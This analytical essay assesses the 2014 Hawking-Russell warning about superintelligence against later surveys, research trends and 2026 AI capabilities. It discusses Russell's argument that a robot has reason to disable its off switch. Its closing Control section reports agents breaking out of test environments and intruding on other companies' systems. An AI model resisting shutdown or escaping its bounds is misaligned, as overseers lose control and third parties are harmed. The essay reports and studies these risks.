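In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Cotton-Barratt (2015) favoured working on risks earlier, "all else being equal". Nobody knows when the risks will come, and more people will probably work on them in future. Since each extra worker adds less than the one before, a researcher does more good while the field is small. The nearsightedness Ord describes is one of the things that may not be equal, so the two papers are compatible.

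In his Puerto Rico slides, Russell also suggested research, including a formal theory that could settle questions such as whether a machine can change its own main goal. He asked whether it's easier to verify that a machine is safe than to make decisions as good as the machine's. He also proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people value by watching how people act. Russell presented these ideas to researchers a month before Ng said that he didn't know how to work on the problem.

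In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell developed one of these ideas. He argued that even a robot sent only to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. He proposed that the robot should aim to satisfy human values, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from people's choices.

A made-up example shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the plan is worth 4 on average (8 minus 4). If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the plan only if it is bad, the average is 8, so the robot does better by letting her decide. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

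This works only if the owner recognises the bad plan in time, which is hard when the machine plans further ahead than she does. It also assumes that engineers will be able to build this kind of uncertainty into the machines that eventually matter, and Ord would say that nobody could know that in 2016. So the result doesn't prove that early work reduces the danger, but it does give a definite answer to a specific question, and nobody has a comparable result about sewage on Mars.

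Some safety research is useful long before superintelligence arrives. Russell's example was a domestic robot that cooks the cat because it doesn't know that the cat has sentimental value. A company that sells household robots has to solve a small version of this problem to stay in business. Ng's argument is weakest here, because this research is useful even if he is right that superintelligence is centuries away.

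### How AI differs from aliens

The aliens are certain to arrive, and on a known date. Neither is true of superintelligence, which on the whole weakens the comparison. A danger that may never come deserves less effort than one that will, as in the example where Ng is probably right. The comparison also makes the experts' behaviour look stranger than it was. It would be complacent to ignore a message they believed, but many AI researchers didn't believe they had received one. The missing date does make AI more urgent in one way, because aliens due in 30 years leave 30 years to prepare, whereas superintelligence could come sooner than anyone expects.

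Another difference is that the aliens already exist and superintelligence doesn't. Nobody can study superintelligence yet, and its design may be one that nobody has thought of, which weakens the case for starting early, for the reason Ord gave. But researchers can study weaker machines in the meantime, and they would have no equivalent for aliens still on their way. Together, these points are a reason to start some work now and leave some for later.

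The biggest difference between AI and the aliens is that people build AI. Humanity could do little in 50 years to change a superior civilisation's goals, but it can influence the goals of its own machines, and perhaps decide not to build them. This strengthens the argument considerably, because preparation is more likely to work. The article oddly omits this point, which Russell had already made at Dulwich.

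Harris didn't believe that people could simply slow down when they get close, even if they control the date. He said that there was "no brake to pull", and that companies and governments in a race would do whatever was easiest first. Russell similarly argues in his slides that commercial and military momentum will only grow and that standards and regulations take a long time to develop. If they are right, people have the most influence at the beginning.

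### Russell's answer to Mars

Russell replied directly to Ng in October 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He attributed to Ng the view that the risk is like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". This wording combines the worrying from Ng's 2016 version with "the planet Mars" from his 2015 version. Russell took it as a claim that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about, and he didn't mention that Ng saw nothing productive to do.

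He answered that the right time to worry depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

The asteroid is in one way a better example than the aliens, because engineers would know they had to move a rock. But for the same reason, the example assumes that the problem is tractable. Like the alien example, it also includes an arrival date.

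Russell also gave a better reply, which was that the Mars comparison relies on a feeling that nobody would try to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought AI research was more like sending everyone to Mars without asking what they would "breathe, drink, or eat" there.

This changes the kind of problem as well as the odds. Overpopulation builds up over generations, so the settlers would see it coming and could build more housing or have fewer children. Without air they would die within minutes, so engineers have to solve that problem before the ship leaves. They could start today, because they already know the settlers will need air.

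Whether it's reasonable to wait for problems to appear depends largely on how a dangerous AI would go wrong. Waiting is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly and people can correct it, as with overpopulation, but not if the first serious failure is also the last, as with the lack of air. Ng's comparison fits the slow case and Russell's the sudden one, but neither shows which case AI will resemble.

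### Ng asks for a conversation

In June 2023 Ng said publicly that he wanted a real conversation about whether AI could cause human extinction. He respected many of the people who had signed a recent letter about the danger, but he didn't understand how AI posed it. He asked who had a thoughtful view and whom he should talk to.

Ng was asking how the harm would happen, not how distant or tractable the problem was. He had expressed the same doubt in 2015, when he said he saw no path for software to turn evil, but the Mars line drew more attention. The story of the alien message doesn't answer this doubt, because people readily imagine that aliens have plans of their own. Ng needed the argument that Russell had left out of the 2014 article, that a machine can do harm without turning evil, by pursuing the goal people gave it.

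## What surveys, research counts and AI's record show

Researchers have since collected data on some of the 2014 article's claims about complacent experts, scarce research and the abilities of future machines. Comparisons with aliens and Mars can't settle whether those claims were right, and the data are less precise than they look.

### What experts thought in 2013

Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, shortly before the article appeared, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when the experts expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and what they thought would follow. Of the 549 people they approached across four groups, 170 replied (31%).

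The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040, and a 75% chance that a machine far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

But two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the groups differed a lot.

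| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
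| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The most-cited authors are the best test of the article. They were hopeful on the whole, giving good outcomes a 60% chance and bad ones 21%, including 8% for an existential catastrophe. That 8% is high for such an outcome, and it's hard to call people who give that answer unconcerned. Their answers are consistent with the article's complaint that experts weren't acting. An expert who sees an 8% chance of catastrophe and works on something else fits that complaint well, unless she thinks, as Ord did, that most of the work is better done later.

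These authors were less sure that superintelligence would arrive within "a few decades". They gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, which together imply a probability of about 25% by 2080. Slower and faster routes would raise that figure.

People who find the subject silly are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's, calling it biased and "a waste of time". The two then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers. Those answers gave no sign that the majority who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three are too few to settle the question.

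Some computer scientists were also concerned long before the article appeared. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Does "more than 25 years" mean "no threat"?

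In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, cited his own poll to argue that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the field's main professional association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf that March. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

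Eighty fellows replied (41%). None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on an early date, and he thought the experts in his own surveys put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

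They were right that people's estimates of when superintelligence will arrive don't show how dangerous they think it will be. But their statistic is less alarming than it sounds, because "on balance bad" covers outcomes far milder than extinction, and only 29 people in that group had replied. Etzioni's data also gave him some support, since the 20 fellows who answered "never" had no reason to fear a superintelligence.

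Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, which his poll had provided. He didn't defend the inference that superintelligence poses no threat because it is far off, and he said of the remaining disagreements that "time will tell".

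### Newer surveys

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Results depend heavily on who takes part. When the organisers of a Harvard event put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%.

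The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023, the median researcher saw an even chance that machines would be able to do what people do by 2047. When the surveyors asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Full automation is a higher bar, but such a large gap suggests that the researchers don't have settled views about AI's future.

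In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to asking researchers for such forecasts. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). In their sample, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

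O'Donovan and colleagues rightly offer the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, but it doesn't conflict with the 2023 median of 5%. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Asking for one worry measures priorities, and Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek would have said that researchers' priorities were wrong.

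The two teams also disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 survey, gives 4%. Both are correct. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire, but the analysis included only 4,260 (4.3%).

Either way, more than nine in ten did not respond, and their reasons varied. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. But she ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do extra work. If most people who didn't respond were like Mitchell, the low response rates wouldn't distort the results much, but the results would exaggerate concern if most were like Dreyfus.

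Experts in more recent surveys sound more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. Most recently, in November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

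Some people inside the companies have gone further. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. But people who speak out are even less representative than survey respondents.

### How good are the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", who have done well in earlier forecasting contests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as a system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the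 median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Headlines tend to leave out the "if" in conditional forecasts, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century. If the chance that it arrives this century is 80%, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is only about 40%.

Nobody knows how good these people are at forecasting decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014 that AI scientists are experts at building AI, but that their record of predicting its progress was "mixed at best". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts for a single year, which is much easier, but skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to thirty.

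Early evidence suggests that experts have recently underestimated how fast AI is improving. In April 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

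In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward each. Another quarter gave only a 30% chance. OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems in September 2026.

### Was research neglected?

The neglect claim is about what people were working on, so opinion polls can't test it. Muehlhauser wrote in the same 2014 essay that "small but increasing resources" went to studying the risk and how to reduce it. He was in a good position to know, but he also had some interest in the answer, because his institute depended on donations and was one of the four that the article named.

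The response to an offer of funding is more telling. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, with a twelve-page list of research questions. More than 150 people signed at first, including Hawking, Russell and Elon Musk. Etzioni also signed, although he thought coverage of the risks was unfair to the field. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reported that the institute had received hundreds of grant proposals and funded dozens.

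So many researchers were willing to work on the subject once funding was available, and a lack of money had probably held some of them back. The number of proposals may overstate this, because academics know how to describe their existing work in terms that suit a funder.

The letter reuses the article's line about civilisation being a product of human intelligence, and Tegmark helped produce both. These links don't show that the article led to the grants, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference also came between the article and the grants.

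In his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, Hawking updated the article's claim about how little research there was. The book, which colleagues and his family completed after his death in March 2018, reuses much of the article but adds after that claim, "Fortunately, this is now changing."

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, later counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Research on the subject had by then spread far beyond the four institutes named in the 2014 warning, but it still made up only roughly 2% of all AI research, and only part of it concerned controlling a superintelligence.

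The institutes have since changed in different ways. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. MIRI turned from technical research to public communication and policy because it had come to doubt the research would succeed in time. Cambridge made its centre part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Future of Life Institute grew into a campaigning organisation.

Much of the research moved into the companies that build AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026, quotes an "AI alignment research engineer" at OpenAI, a job title few people would have recognized in 2014. The engineer said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", and others complained that employers celebrated staff who built new models more than staff who urged caution.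 The part of the neglect claim about non-profit institutes is clearly out of date. People, including the companies' own employees, still disagree about whether the companies do enough.

Russell and Tegmark now ask for much more than research. Both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Russell said the proposal was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

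### The four imagined abilities

Hawking and his co-authors imagined machines surpassing people at research, persuasion, weapons design and trading. They meant superhuman machines and gave no dates, so the failures of current systems aren't evidence against what they imagined. The successes of current systems show that some of these abilities can arrive before superintelligence.

The evidence is strongest in research. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that they can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work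 with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the invention. But OpenAI released a collection of further results on 6 October, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as analysis and research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model did any task to the standard it expects of its staff. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

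Machines can solve a Millennium problem but can't do a research analyst's job, probably in part because a computer can check a proof. Thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches, and little is lost when one fails. Nobody has a program that checks whether a finding is interesting. AI has therefore out-invented people only where success has an exact definition. This is less than the scenario in the article but far more than most experts expected by 2026.

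In May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in Nature Human Behaviour in which 900 people took part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. The participants were ordinary Americans debating set topics, whereas a head of government has advisers and much more at stake. But GPT-4 was already two years old when the study was published.

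**Weapons.** A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them. The team worked only on computers, made no toxins and helped suppliers fix most of the weakness. Humans could understand the redesigned proteins, but the proteins got past safeguards based on what people already understood, which is a smaller version of the problem of weapons beyond human understanding.

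**Markets.** It would be hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI system was beating the market. A trading firm that publishes how its system does this soon loses its advantage, so the firms with the best evidence have the most reason to keep it secret. Public trading contests between chatbots mostly test systems that nobody would trust with large sums.

### Control

The incidents of 2026 don't fit the article's division between the short-term question of who controls AI and the long-term question of whether anyone can control it. The Jerusalem Post recounts that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Hendrix (2026) mentions in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems.

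Nobody had stolen these agents or told them to attack anyone. Their developers were in charge but failed to keep them within bounds, years before anything most experts would call superintelligence. This fits Russell's argument about goals better than the article's picture of a distant problem, although the fact that an agent broke into a system doesn't prove that it would resist being switched off.

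People could still intervene after the breach. OpenAI published a report on it in August and in September held back a model more powerful than those it had released.
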